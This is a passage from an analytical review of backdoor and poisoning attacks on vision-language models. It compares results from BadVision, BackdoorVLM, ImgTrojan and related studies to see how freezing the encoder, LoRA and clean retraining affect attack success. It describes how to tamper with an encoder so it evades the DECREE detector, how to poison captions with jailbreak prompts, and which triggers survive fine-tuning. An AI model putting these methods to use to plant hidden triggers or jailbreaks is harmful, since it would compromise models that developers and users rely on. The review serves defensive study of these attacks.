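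A trainable encoder could make Shadowcast harder to carry out. Shadowcast uses many different images but no overlay, and that combination failed in the fully trainable classifier. An attacker could add the overlay, but a 30% overlay of another picture is probably much easier to notice in a large photo than in a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR image.

Two things could make the benefit smaller. CIFAR-10 contains many correctly labelled airplanes, which helped keep the target's features where they were during training. A VLM's fine-tuning data may contain no correctly captioned check-engine lights, so training could change the features of the poison and the real light together. People who train the encoder also often give it a low learning rate, as *VisionFoundry* did, so its features may barely change. Running Shadowcast on the same data with a frozen and a trainable encoder would show how large the benefit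 is.

### Photos poisoned by their owners

Feature-level poisoning can also protect people from unwanted fine-tuning. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DP2-VL*, consider someone who collects a stranger's photos from social media, captions them with the person's name and relationships, and fine-tunes a VLM on them with LoRA. The model can then identify the person in new photos. To prevent this, the photos' owner poisons them before posting by altering the images.

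The alteration moves each photo's features, measured after the projector, toward the opposite of their original direction, whereas Shadowcast makes photos resemble another concept. The model then learns to connect the name with these displaced features, which ordinary photos of the person don't have. Both methods limit pixel changes to 8/255.

Miao and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, applying rank-128 LoRA to what they describe as the projection and attention layers. The table shows the share of test cases in which the fine-tuned model identified the person, so low numbers mean the owner's poison worked.

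| Share of photos altered | General prompts | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| 40% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| 60% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 50.7% | 66.5% |
| 100% | 2.1% | 7.2% |

When the owner had altered every photo, LoRA fine-tuning almost completely failed to teach the model who the person was. With 20% of the photos unaltered, however, the model identified the person about half the time in response to general prompts and two thirds of the time in response to direct questions. The model learns the true connection between face and name from the clean photos, and the altered ones don't contradict it because they carry the same name. Shadowcast's poisons compete directly with clean examples of the same concept, so a small amount of clean data may not weaken them as much.

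Cleaning the images before training also helped the fine-tuner. When every photo had been altered, JPEG compression at quality 50 raised the identification rate for general prompts from 2.1% to 24.4%. DiffPure, which uses an image-generating diffusion model to remove small perturbations, raised it to 28.2%. Both results are far below the original 94%.

These experiments show that LoRA, even at a fairly high rank, doesn't by itself overcome a poison that acts through the image features. They don't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, or a frozen encoder with a trainable one. The method also worked on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, but Miao and colleagues made new alterations for each model. A photo owner can't know which model a stranger will use, so the results may overstate how well the method protects photos in practice.

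### A backdoor already inside the encoder

Shadowcast and DP2-VL both start from a clean encoder. An attacker might instead tamper with the encoder and publish it for other people to build on. Liu and Zhang's BadVision attack tampers with the encoder through training, so the victim's fine-tuning data can be entirely clean.

The attacker starts with a public encoder F and chooses a target image, such as a cat on a rug. While F is still unchanged, the attacker optimizes one faint pattern Δ that moves the features of any photo toward those of the target. The attacker then fine-tunes a copy of the encoder, F′, on 5,000 ordinary photos, aiming for high cosine similarity between three pairs of features:

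- F′(x + Δ) and F(target), so that any photo with the pattern looks like the cat to the rest of the model
- F′(x) and F(x), so that ordinary photos keep their usual features
- F′(x + δ) and F(x + δ), where δ is some other perturbation, so that the encoder doesn't become unusually sensitive to patterns in general

The third aim is meant to defeat detectors. The detector DECREE searches for small patterns that make an encoder give similar features to many different images, and scores below 0.1 suggest a backdoor. It flagged encoders tampered with by an older method, BadEncoder, but missed the BadVision version of CLIP, which scored 0.220, close to the clean encoder's 0.223.

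Across five datasets, LLaVA-1.5 with the tampered CLIP encoder described the target in 100% of its captions for images with the pattern. MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder, reached 98% to 99%. A pattern of the same maximum strength, optimized against the untampered CLIP encoder, succeeded only 10% to 53% of the time, so most of BadVision's reliability came from changing the encoder.

Clean performance fell only slightly on LLaVA-1.5. CIDEr on COCO captions fell from 91.2 to 86.6, and accuracy on the VQAv2 question-answering benchmark fell from 78.5% to 78.4%. BadEncoder, by contrast, reduced LLaVA's caption CIDEr to 3.5 even on clean images, which any user would notice.

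Freezing this encoder preserves the backdoor exactly. Limiting changes to the language model with LoRA doesn't help either, because the language model is working normally when it receives the features of a cat and describes a cat. Adding clean data to the fine-tuning set can't dilute the poison, since the poison was never in that set. The tampered encoder also worked in the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 without further backdoor training, again with 100% success.

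Unfreezing the encoder doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. The supplement to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* describes fine-tuning the tampered CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean Flickr images for three passes. ASR was still 94.7% on COCO, 94.0% on GQA and 93.8% on VQAv2. None of the clean images contains the pattern, so this training doesn't directly penalize the encoder's response to it. However, the supplement doesn't give the learning rate or the training loss, and a more aggressive procedure might remove more of the backdoor, though it might also reduce ordinary accuracy.

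Planting such a precise backdoor through data alone seems much harder. Liu and Zhang tried two existing attacks that poison an encoder's training data. These raised the similarity between triggered images and the target by about 0.03 at most, and by about 0.01 or less in most tests. BadVision raised it from 0.29 to 0.85 on another CLIP encoder. The older attacks were designed for classification, so one designed for this purpose might do better, but for now the main risk comes from encoders that someone else has modified.

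Liu and Zhang also acknowledge that image processing during online sharing may destroy the pattern and keep the backdoor from activating. They advise developers to use encoders from official, certified sources. That advice matters more than any training setting for someone who plans to freeze the encoder.

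## Experiments that change which parts are trained

*BackdoorVLM* supplies part of the missing comparison. For one trigger on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it keeps the poisoned data the same and varies which parts of the model train on it. The researchers took 20,000 clean examples (captions, visual questions and longer dialogues) and added about 1,000 poisoned ones, for a poisoning rate of roughly 5%. Each poisoned image has a 30-pixel square of random noise pasted in a random position. They ran the experiment separately for five unwanted behaviours:

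- refusing to answer, always in the same words
- adding a fixed sentence to an otherwise normal answer
- complying with harmful requests (jailbreak)
- calling a car a banana
- answering as if the picture were the Mona Lisa, which the benchmark calls perceptual hijack

### One patch, six ways to train

The table shows the ASR for each behaviour. The last column gives the range of accuracy on clean visual questions across the five runs in each row. The original model scored 76.7% on these questions.

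| Parts trained | Refusal | Added sentence | Jailbreak | Car as banana | Mona Lisa | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% | 75.6–75.8% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% | 75.1–75.3% |
| Language model and projector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% | 75.1–75.4% |
| Everything | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% | 74.3–75.2% |
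| LoRA on language model and projector | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 82.3% | 93.6% | 74.0–74.5% |
| LoRA on everything | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 21.1% | 99.9% | 71.9–72.4% |

The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the encoder is frozen. Freezing it lowered ASR for all five behaviours, but by less than five points for refusals, added sentences and jailbreaks, where the attack still worked more than 95% of the time. ASR fell by 12 points for the car backdoor and by 39 for the Mona Lisa backdoor. Clean accuracy was no worse with the encoder frozen, and caption scores were about the same. In this experiment, freezing the encoder was a weak defence that helped mainly when the attacker wanted the model to misread the image.

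The number of trainable weights doesn't explain the results. The encoder is much smaller than the language model, yet training only the encoder gave the Mona Lisa backdoor an attack success rate of 85.6%, compared with 45.7% for training only the language model. For the car backdoor, training only the language model gave the higher rate.

### Refusing is easier than seeing the Mona Lisa

When only the language model was trained, it refused to answer 99.6% of the time if the patch was present. The frozen encoder's features must therefore have contained enough information to detect the patch. The Mona Lisa backdoor used the same patch and encoder but succeeded less than half the time, so the difficulty was probably in producing the answer rather than in detecting the patch.

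All the poisoned examples for a refusal backdoor have the same answer, so each one trains the model to produce the same words. The answers in the Mona Lisa data vary with the question. To make them, the researchers replaced the original photo with the painting and had LLaVA-1.5 answer based on the painting, pointing out any mismatch with the question.

The original model could already answer questions about the Mona Lisa when it received the painting's features. A trainable encoder can learn to produce those features whenever it detects the patch, which leaves the language model nothing new to learn. If the encoder is frozen, the language model receives features of, say, a street scene and has to learn to ignore them. This would explain why the encoder was the most useful single part to train for this attack, though the researchers didn't inspect the features to check.

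Calling a car a banana requires a smaller change. The model should still describe the intersection and the traffic light correctly, but say "banana" instead of "car". A language model can do that by swapping one word, whereas an encoder would have to alter the car's features without changing the rest of the scene. The training data also included correctly labeled photos of cars without the patch, so the model had to learn to make the swap only when the patch was present.

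BadVision, the encoder-tampering attack, reached 52.7% on the Mona Lisa task, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training of the encoder on poisoned data. The benchmark used the same image trigger across methods instead of a pattern optimized for the encoder, which may explain why BadVision did much worse than in Liu and Zhang's tests.

### LoRA did not weaken the backdoors

In the fifth row, training the language model and projector with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning raised ASR for all five behaviours. ASR rose from 59.5% to 93.6% for the Mona Lisa backdoor and from 64.8% to 82.3% for the car backdoor, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. Some theoretical work on language models predicts instead that LoRA should resist backdoors.

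The two recipes may not have trained the model equally hard, though. *BackdoorVLM* describes a single learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, for all its LLaVA-1.5 runs and doesn't report the LoRA rank or the constant that scales the correction. Depending on that constant, a rate that suits full fine-tuning may be too low or too high for LoRA. Every fine-tuned model had lower clean accuracy than the original model's 76.7%, and the LoRA models had the lowest, so LoRA seems to have changed the model's behaviour more than full fine-tuning did. A gentler LoRA run might have produced a weaker backdoor and better accuracy.

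The unreported LoRA rank also matters. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that control robots from images and instructions, tested its own backdoor at LoRA ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the attack became more successful as the rank increased. The size of the effect may differ in models that produce text rather than robot movements, but a comparison of full fine-tuning with LoRA at a single unknown rank is weak evidence about LoRA in general.

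A backdoor doesn't seem to need a high rank, at least in the projector. *ProjLens* trained the whole projector on poisoned data, subtracted its original weights, and split the difference into rank-one components. It then added the largest components back to a clean projector. With one component the refusal backdoor didn't work at all, but with three in each of the projector's two layers its success rate reached 75.4%. Typical LoRA ranks, such as 8 or 16, are more than high enough to represent such a change. However, the components came from an unrestricted training run, so the experiment doesn't show whether training under a rank limit would find a similar solution.

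With LoRA on the whole model, including the encoder, four backdoors worked almost every time, but the car backdoor worked only 21.1% of the time. The model called cars bananas 12.8% of the time even without a patch. It had partly learned the wrong word without learning to use it only when the patch was present. This recipe also had the lowest clean accuracy of the six, so it is a poor protection.

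BadToken, an attack in which the adversary controls the training, also applies LoRA to every part of the model. It adds a penalty that keeps the image embeddings close to those of a clean encoder and projector. The refusal backdoor still reached a 99.9% success rate, and accuracy fell to 65.6%. The adversary also adds loss terms that strengthen the attack, so this isn't a fair test of the penalty as a defence, but it shows that a backdoor can survive a constraint on the image embeddings.

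### How large a difference is noise?

*BackdoorVLM* reports one result for each setting and no repeated runs. The supplement does contain what appears to be an accidental repeat. It tests the same patch at about 5% on LLaVA-1.5, with the benchmark's default recipe of training the language model and projector:

| | Refusal | Added sentence | Jailbreak | Car as banana | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
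| Main comparison | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| Supplement | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 71.7% | 65.4% |

The results differ by up to seven points, and clean accuracy differs by about one. If the two setups were identical, the one-point accuracy loss from LoRA could be chance, as could the small drops from freezing the encoder in the refusal, sentence and jailbreak runs. The 14-point gain on the Mona Lisa task from adding the projector to the language model is only about twice the gap between the repeats, so it is suggestive at best. The 39-point effect of the encoder and the 34-point effect of LoRA on the same task are harder to attribute to chance.

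Using one learning rate for every part also affects the comparison. With a lower rate for the encoder, as in *VisionFoundry*, the backdoor results might fall between those in the frozen and trainable rows.

### With 200 poisoned examples instead of 1,000

The benchmark's main tests poison about 1% of the data, or 200 examples, and always keep the encoder frozen. The next table combines their results with the supplement's LLaVA-1.5 results at 5% poisoning. The blended trigger is a Hello Kitty picture at 20% opacity, and the "whole image" trigger replaces the photo with one fixed picture. The text trigger is the made-up word "BadMagic" somewhere in the instruction.

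| Trigger | Rate | Refusal | Added sentence | Jailbreak | Car as banana | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.3% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| Patch | 5% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 71.7% | 65.4% |
| Stripes | 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.0% | 25.1% | 8.6% |
| Stripes | 5% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 92.3% |
| Blended | 1% | 97.3% | 93.5% | 95.4% | 70.2% | 93.8% |
| Blended | 5% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 77.8% | 98.1% |
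| Whole image | 1% | 99.9% | – | 99.7% | – | 98.9% |
| Text | 1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 73.0% | 98.4% |

At 1%, the patch and stripe triggers failed. Their jailbreak figures look higher, but without any trigger these models still complied with 26% to 28% of harmful requests and called cars bananas 10% to 11% of the time.

The frozen encoder may explain these failures, since a small patch barely changes its features, but the benchmark has no run at 1% with a trainable encoder to show whether the patch would have worked there. When the researchers trained for longer on the same 200 poisoned examples, the patch's ASR rose over the first few passes through the data for behaviours that mainly concern text, such as refusals. The car and Mona Lisa backdoors remained unreliable even after five passes. Some of the apparent protection at 1% therefore came from stopping after two passes, and a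 user who trains for longer would lose it.

An attacker can also choose a stronger trigger, such as a faint picture blended over the whole photo. At 5% with the encoder frozen, the blended picture reached 98.1% on the Mona Lisa task, almost the same as the patch achieved with everything trainable. The 39 points that freezing gained against the patch are therefore of little use if the attacker switches to the blended picture.

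Qwen2.5-VL-7B was more resistant than LLaVA to the blended trigger at 1%, with ASRs from 29.9% for the added sentence to 72.2% for the Mona Lisa. Both models' encoders were frozen, so freezing can't explain the difference. The whole-image trigger still reached ASRs of 94.9% for refusals, 100% for jailbreaks and 79.1% for the Mona Lisa on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The benchmark also included Shadowcast, the feature-matching attack, with 200 poisons meant to make the models call cars bananas. It scored 0.0% on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. That isn't evidence for freezing, because Xu and colleagues succeeded against LLaVA-1.5 with its encoder frozen and far fewer poisons. According to the benchmark paper, Shadowcast was designed for similar concepts, such as two politicians or two warning lights. Correctly described cars are also common in COCO captions, so the poisons probably faced much more competition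 from clean examples than poisons about a warning light would.

### Why a text trigger gets past a frozen encoder

Three kinds of text trigger (one odd word, several odd words, or a full sentence) each exceeded 97% at a 1% poisoning rate on both models for every behaviour except the car backdoor. On that one they ranged from 18.2% to 77.5%. These strings never pass through the encoder. To see what freezing another part might do, write the model's answer as

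M(P(F(I)), x)

where F is the encoder, P the projector, M the language model, I the image and x the instruction. A text trigger changes only x.

Freezing the language model should be more effective against text triggers in a LLaVA-style model. If only F and P can change, the image vectors P(F(I)) are the same whether or not the instruction contains the trigger. Training would have to find image vectors that make the unchanged M answer the plain question normally but misbehave when "BadMagic" is added. That seems hard, since M never learned to treat the word as special. This remains a prediction, because the benchmark tested its six training recipes only with the patch. The prediction doesn't apply to Flamingo-style models, whose trainable cross-attention layers sit inside the language model and process the text. *VL-Trojan* planted text triggers in such a model with the original language-model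 weights frozen.

When a backdoor has both a text and an image trigger, the model tends to learn only the text. *BackdoorVLM* paired the word "BadMagic" with the noise patch at a 1% poisoning rate. The word alone then made LLaVA-1.5 refuse every time, while the patch alone never did. The word was enough to predict the poisoned answers, so the model could fit them without also linking them to the image.

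The researchers then added counterexamples that contained only one of the two triggers and had normal answers, so the model had to detect both triggers to fit the data. With the random patch, LLaVA-1.5 largely failed to do this, refusing 79.1% of the time for the word alone and 81.7% for the word and patch together. With a patch and text trigger optimized by the *VL-Trojan* method, it refused 9.3% and 98.8% of the time, respectively. The encoder was frozen in both cases, so the result fits the overlap explanation for weak triggers. Qwen2.5-VL learned to distinguish the two cases even with the random patch (9.8% and 93.6%), so the overlap must depend on the model.

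### Training nothing but the projector

*BackdoorVLM* does not test the most restrictive common recipe, which freezes the encoder and language model and trains only the projector. The closest match is the context-shielded attack study by Zhang and colleagues, in which four ordinary triggers nearly always worked on captions. Like *BackdoorVLM*, it uses a 30-pixel square of noise in a random position and a 5% poisoning rate. The patch also reached 100% attack success on visual questions, with clean accuracy at 75.7%. These figures are averages over three random seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

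The attacker's answer was a fixed string, so the fair comparison is with the refusal column of *BackdoorVLM*, where every recipe also exceeded 99%. The projector result doesn't show how well such a small part could learn the Mona Lisa backdoor. In *ProjLens*, a projector did learn to caption any triggered photo as a pink elephant flying in the sky, but it only had to learn one sentence rather than answers to varied questions.

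Researchers also tend to use a higher learning rate when they train only the projector. Zhang and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate in *BackdoorVLM*. Freezing most of the model limits which weights can change, but people who do it often compensate by changing the remaining weights more.

The study's main attack instead plants a backdoor that stays dormant until someone deploys the model with token compression, which saves time by discarding most of the image vectors. The adversary controls the training and releases the finished model. Zhang and colleagues tried the attack with only the projector trained and again with LoRA on the language model as well. For compressors that discard vectors before the language model, ASR was 96.9% with the projector alone and 96.7% with LoRA added. For compressors that discard them inside the language model, it was 99.7% and 97.3%. Training the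 additional weights did not help the attacker, because training the projector was already enough.

Projector-only training fails against some patterns. In *ProjLens*, a patch 7 pixels wide produced almost no refusals, while a 14-pixel patch of the same colour added an unwanted sentence. The behaviours differ, so size may not be the only reason. Still, using a 30-pixel patch would not be hard for an attacker.

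### The layers that learned a jailbreak

One VLM study found the projector nearly useless to the attacker. In *ImgTrojan* (2024, published at NAACL 2025), Tao, Zhong and colleagues poisoned LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary photos that share no visible trigger. They replaced each photo's description with a jailbreak prompt, which is text that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. An attacker later uploads one of those photos and asks for a description. The model writes out the jailbreak prompt, which makes it more likely to obey the harmful request that the attacker makes in the next turn.

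Of the 9,198 training images, 92 (1%) were poisoned. The researchers froze the encoder and used LoRA. They compared the usual training setup with runs that trained only the projector or only four layers of the language model. They also compared two jailbreak prompts. In "AntiGPT", the user asks the model to play its own opposite, and in "hypothetical response", the user asks for a detailed answer from a fictional character.

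| Parts trained | AntiGPT | Hypothetical response |
|---|---|---|
| Projector and whole language model | 83.5% | 28.1% |
| Projector | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| First four layers | 44.7% | 14.3% |
| Middle four layers | 65.2% | 62.7% |
| Last four layers | 44.9% | 31.6% |

The original LLaVA-1.5 complied with 21.6% of the harmful requests, and a model fine-tuned on the same images without poison complied with 8.8%. The projector-only rates are therefore hard to distinguish from those without an attack. Training only the projector still taught the model the task. Its descriptions of clean images scored above 6 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference text, compared with 1.9 for the original model and 6.8 for the cleanly fine-tuned one. Tao and colleagues conclude that the effect comes mainly from the language model.

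That conclusion probably holds for this attack, but it doesn't mean projector-only training is safe in general. A noise patch gives the projector one pattern to recognize in every poisoned image. In this attack, the projector would have to distinguish 92 unrelated photos from thousands of similar ones and map each to the same long text. A language model has far more capacity for that kind of memorization. The poisoning rate was also lower than in the studies where projector backdoors succeeded.

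The differences among the layers are less certain. With the hypothetical prompt, training four middle layers gave more than twice the ASR of training the whole language model, which is odd if the attack simply benefits from more trainable weights. The ASR also depends on which model judges whether responses are harmful. The table uses ChatGPT, and when Tao and colleagues used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 instead, the 83.5% fell to 44.6%. A 20-point gap between two groups of layers could therefore come from the choice of judge as easily as from which layers were trained.

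In the same study, the AntiGPT attack reached a success rate of 60.0%, or 80.0% according to Llama Guard, with only one poisoned photo in the whole training set. The hypothetical prompt failed with nine or fewer photos, never exceeding 8.3%. The encoder was frozen throughout, but this did not prevent the AntiGPT attack because the attacker needed only a photo that the model could recognize again, not a subtle pattern.

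### Training the model again on clean data

Tao and colleagues then took the model poisoned with 92 photos and fine-tuned it on 10,000 clean examples from LLaVA's instruction data. They tested it both with the two-turn method and with the harmful request sent directly alongside the photo.

| Jailbreak prompt | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiGPT | Two turns | 83.5% | 20.3% |
| AntiGPT | Direct | 20.3% | 18.9% |
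| Hypothetical response | Two turns | 28.1% | 39.6% |
| Hypothetical response | Direct | 0.4% | 28.4% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that the attack mostly survives, since ASR held steady or rose in three of the four tests. Comparing the results with the original model's 21.6% compliance rate suggests a different reading. Clean training reduced the strongest attack's ASR to about that level, and ASR in the direct AntiGPT test was already near it before clean training. The two increases may have little to do with the poison, as the researchers suggest that instruction tuning made the model more conversational and so less inclined to refuse. Giving an unpoisoned model the same additional training would have tested this, but they report no such run.

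Clean training removed most of the backdoor, but it also undid much of the earlier fine-tuning. In the AntiGPT model, the BLEU score for ordinary descriptions fell from 6.8 to 2.4, close to the original 1.9.

How long a backdoor lasts seems to depend on whether later training changes the weights that hold it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tests this in OpenVLA-7B, a robot-control model. When the attacker placed the backdoor in the modules that users' fine-tuning changes most, the average attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning was only 10.8%. The study's own attack survives better because it places the backdoor in modules that fine-tuning barely changes.

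Retraining the part that holds the backdoor can work well. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned projectors on 1,000 clean images for two passes, then tested the models with token compression switched on. ASR for all four ordinary triggers fell from at least 99% to zero, but their compression-activated backdoor kept an ASR of 67.1%. That backdoor was already inactive during the clean training, which used all the image vectors, so the training did little to counter the behaviour that appears under compression.

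## Theory and text-only experiments on LoRA

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the most developed argument that LoRA resists backdoors. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, they argue that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but suffers more when some training labels are randomly wrong. (They are a different group from the Liang and colleagues who wrote *VL-Trojan*.) They make the argument mathematically and then test it only on text, mostly with BERT-large, a model from 2018.

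### How training on one example affects another

Suppose a model trains on one example for a single step. The step changes the weights, so it also changes the model's output on other examples. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly two examples are linked in this way:

K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

F is the model's output, which we can treat as a single number, and ∇F(x) lists how much F(x) would change if each trainable weight changed slightly. If ∇F(x) and ∇F(x′) point in similar directions, training on x also changes the output for x′. If K is zero, a small training step on x leaves the output for x′ unchanged.

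For a single layer the kernel is simple. Let h be the vector of n numbers that enters the layer for example x, and h′ the vector for x′. Each output of the layer is w · h, where w is one row of the weight matrix, and its derivative with respect to w is just h. Full fine-tuning therefore gives

K_full = h · h′ = hᵀ I h′

where I is the identity matrix. LoRA computes W₀h + BAh and trains only B and A. B starts at zero, so at the first step a change in A has no effect on the output, and only B matters. The derivative with respect to a row of B is Ah, which gives

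K_LoRA = (Ah) · (Ah′) = hᵀ AᵀA h′

So LoRA replaces I with AᵀA. The identity matrix weights all n input directions equally, but AᵀA has rank at most r. Two examples can differ in any of the remaining n − r directions and still produce the same first update. In a BERT-large layer with 1,024 inputs, rank 8 leaves at least 1,016 such directions.

### A trigger in two dimensions

In an example with n = 2 and r = 1, the first number in h stands for the ordinary content of a sentence and the second for the trigger. A clean sentence is (1, 0), the same sentence with the trigger is (1, 1), and the trigger alone contributes (0, 1). The table shows the kernel of each direction with itself, which measures how fast the layer can learn from that direction.

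| Training | Ordinary content (1, 0) | Trigger (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| LoRA, A = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| LoRA, A = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| LoRA, A = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.64 |

With A = (1, 0), the trigger lies outside the trained subspace and gets no update. The clean and triggered sentences both become Ah = 1, so a training step toward the attacker's answer on the triggered sentence has the same effect on the clean one, and the clean examples counteract it. The same conflict weakens a faint image trigger behind a frozen encoder. If A = (0, 1) instead, the trigger gets as large an update as in full fine-tuning, but the layer can't learn the ordinary content.

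LoRA draws A at random, so it cannot exclude the trigger in particular. Any protection has to come from the overlap created when A maps n dimensions to r, because directions that were perpendicular before the mapping are generally no longer perpendicular after it. If the entries of A are independent and normally distributed, two perpendicular directions end up with a cosine of roughly 1/√r in size, which is 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.04 at rank 512.

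A backdoor attacker wants little overlap, because the model has to change its answers for triggered sentences while keeping its answers for clean ones. Liang and colleagues argue that fewer triggers allow this when the rank is low.

Randomly flipped labels do the most harm when the updates from wrong examples coincide with those from correct examples. With full fine-tuning, the model can fit a wrong label through details specific to that sentence, which disturbs other sentences less. LoRA has only a few directions available, so more of the error lands on directions that many sentences share. Liang and colleagues add that this weakness may not show up in a model that is much larger than its task requires.

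### Problems with the argument

The kernel stays constant during training only in an infinitely wide network, where each weight barely moves. Liang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some fine-tuning of language models comes close to this. For LoRA, though, the assumption begins to fail at the second step, even in the two-dimensional example. Suppose A starts at (1, 0) and B at 0, and the model trains on the triggered sentence (1, 1) to raise the output by 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The first step sets B to 0.1 and leaves A unchanged. The second changes A to (1.009, 0.009), so the trigger direction, which got no update at first, has started to enter the trained subspace. Real training runs for hundreds or thousands of steps, so the initial A doesn't permanently exclude any direction.

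The measure of robustness is also a proxy, and a doubtful one. What Liang and colleagues want to know is how much the weight updates change when a poisoned example x̃ replaces a clean example x. For one step with the same error signal, the squared size of that change is

K(x, x) + K(x̃, x̃) − 2K(x, x̃)

Liang and colleagues use the size of K(x, x̃) instead, and they interpret a larger value as lower robustness. But if the other two terms stay the same, a larger K(x, x̃) means the poison changed the update less. Their interpretation makes more sense if LoRA shrinks all three terms together, since the poison then moves the weights less. However, ordinary examples also move the weights less, and a higher learning rate can reverse both effects. Liang and colleagues say LoRA needs a higher learning rate because its kernel is smaller.

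The theorem that compares the two kernels contains a harmless error. It lists the eigenvalues of AᵀA − I as σ²n (r times) and 0 (n − r times), where σ² is the variance of A's initial entries, but those are the eigenvalues of AᵀA. Subtracting the identity lowers each by 1, so the correct values are σ²n − 1 (r times) and −1 (n − r times). At LoRA's usual σ² = 1/(3n), these are −2/3 and −1. All are negative, as the theorem requires, so a LoRA layer starts with a smaller kernel than a fully trained one.

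A more serious error comes in the next step of the proof, where Liang and colleagues conclude that LoRA has fewer "information bits". They define these as half the logarithm of a product of eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, but the paper writes it as a sum of the eigenvalues themselves. With the correct formula, LoRA can have more information bits. For example, eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1 give −1.15, while a single remaining eigenvalue of 0.9 gives −0.05, so losing a direction raises the total. The idea that low rank crowds directions together doesn't depend on this step, but it provides only a plausible reason to expect some protection, not a reliable estimate of how much.

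### Six text tasks

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on six yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether two questions mean the same thing. They used LoRA at rank 8 by default, trained for up to 10,000 steps and repeated each run with five random seeds.

The label-flipping attack reversed the labels of randomly chosen training examples. LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as more labels were flipped. The gap was small for film reviews and larger for two tasks built on pairs of texts.

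In the backdoor attack, they appended the string "[.*?]" to some training texts and labelled them all 1, then measured accuracy on test texts with the same string added. LoRA did up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on tasks such as film reviews and duplicate questions, and about the same on grammar. On test texts without the string, both kinds of model performed as usual.

Accuracy on triggered text is a confusing measure of a backdoor, because a model that labels every text 1 still scores about 50% when half of the correct labels are 1. The appendix reports accuracy and recall for four more attacks. From these we can calculate the attack success rate, defined here as the share of triggered texts with a correct label of 0 that the model labels 1.

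| Attack | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, LoRA | Implied ASR, full | Implied ASR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several trigger words | 82.9% | 89.1% | 33% | 19% |
| Writing style as trigger | 75.3% | 85.5% | 49% | 27% |
| Clean-label poison | 91.8% | 92.4% | 12% | 11% |
| Poisoned instruction | 51.4% | 53.1% | 99% | 95% |

An unpoisoned model makes the same mistake about 8% of the time. LoRA therefore weakened two of the attacks considerably. The clean-label attack hardly worked on either model, and the poisoned instruction worked almost every time on both.

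Liang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for low-rank LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning, after tuning both for good ordinary performance. Different rates are reasonable, since the same rate affects the two methods differently, but matching the methods on ordinary accuracy doesn't guarantee that they trained equally hard. If a model learns its task early and a backdoor later, two models can have the same accuracy while one is much closer to learning the backdoor.

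### Rank and initialization

Liang and colleagues also varied the rank from 4 to 512. On clean data, the rank made little difference. With a backdoor in the data, accuracy on triggered text fell as the rank rose. With flipped labels, accuracy was worse at low ranks, and for film reviews it dropped sharply below a rank of about 16. They recommend setting the rank as low as the task allows if backdoors are the main worry.

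That advice has a drawback for anyone whose data contains many honest mistakes, as web data often does. The size of the drawback is uncertain because the learning rate may have changed along with the rank. Liang and colleagues used the lower learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for high-rank LoRA as well, and they don't say where "high" begins. Low-rank models may have suffered more from flipped labels partly because a learning rate ten times higher made them fit the wrong labels more strongly. It's harder to explain the backdoor result this way, since a higher learning rate should help the model learn the backdoor.

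Their theory also predicts that smaller initial entries in A give more resistance to backdoors and less to wrong labels. The backdoor results roughly matched the prediction, with smaller initial entries giving higher accuracy on triggered text and less variation between runs. For flipped labels, the initial size made almost no difference. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because LoRA's weights change during training, so the starting values don't fix the kernel.

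The backdoor effect also depends on how the initial weights are drawn. In tests with 0.15% of the data poisoned, Xavier initialization, a standard method, gave 91.3% accuracy at a variance scale of 0.33 and 88.5% at a scale of 2. The standard deviation between runs at the larger scale was 6.4 points, more than twice the difference. With a plain Gaussian, accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 92.6%. Initialization seems to have a weak effect compared with rank.

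### A jailbreak backdoor in a generative model

LLaMA-3.2-3B is the closest model in the paper to a VLM because it also generates text, while BERT-large chooses between two labels. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, and poisoned 2% of the data so that a trigger would make the model comply with harmful requests.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
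|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Virtual prompt injection | 86.9% | 84.8% |

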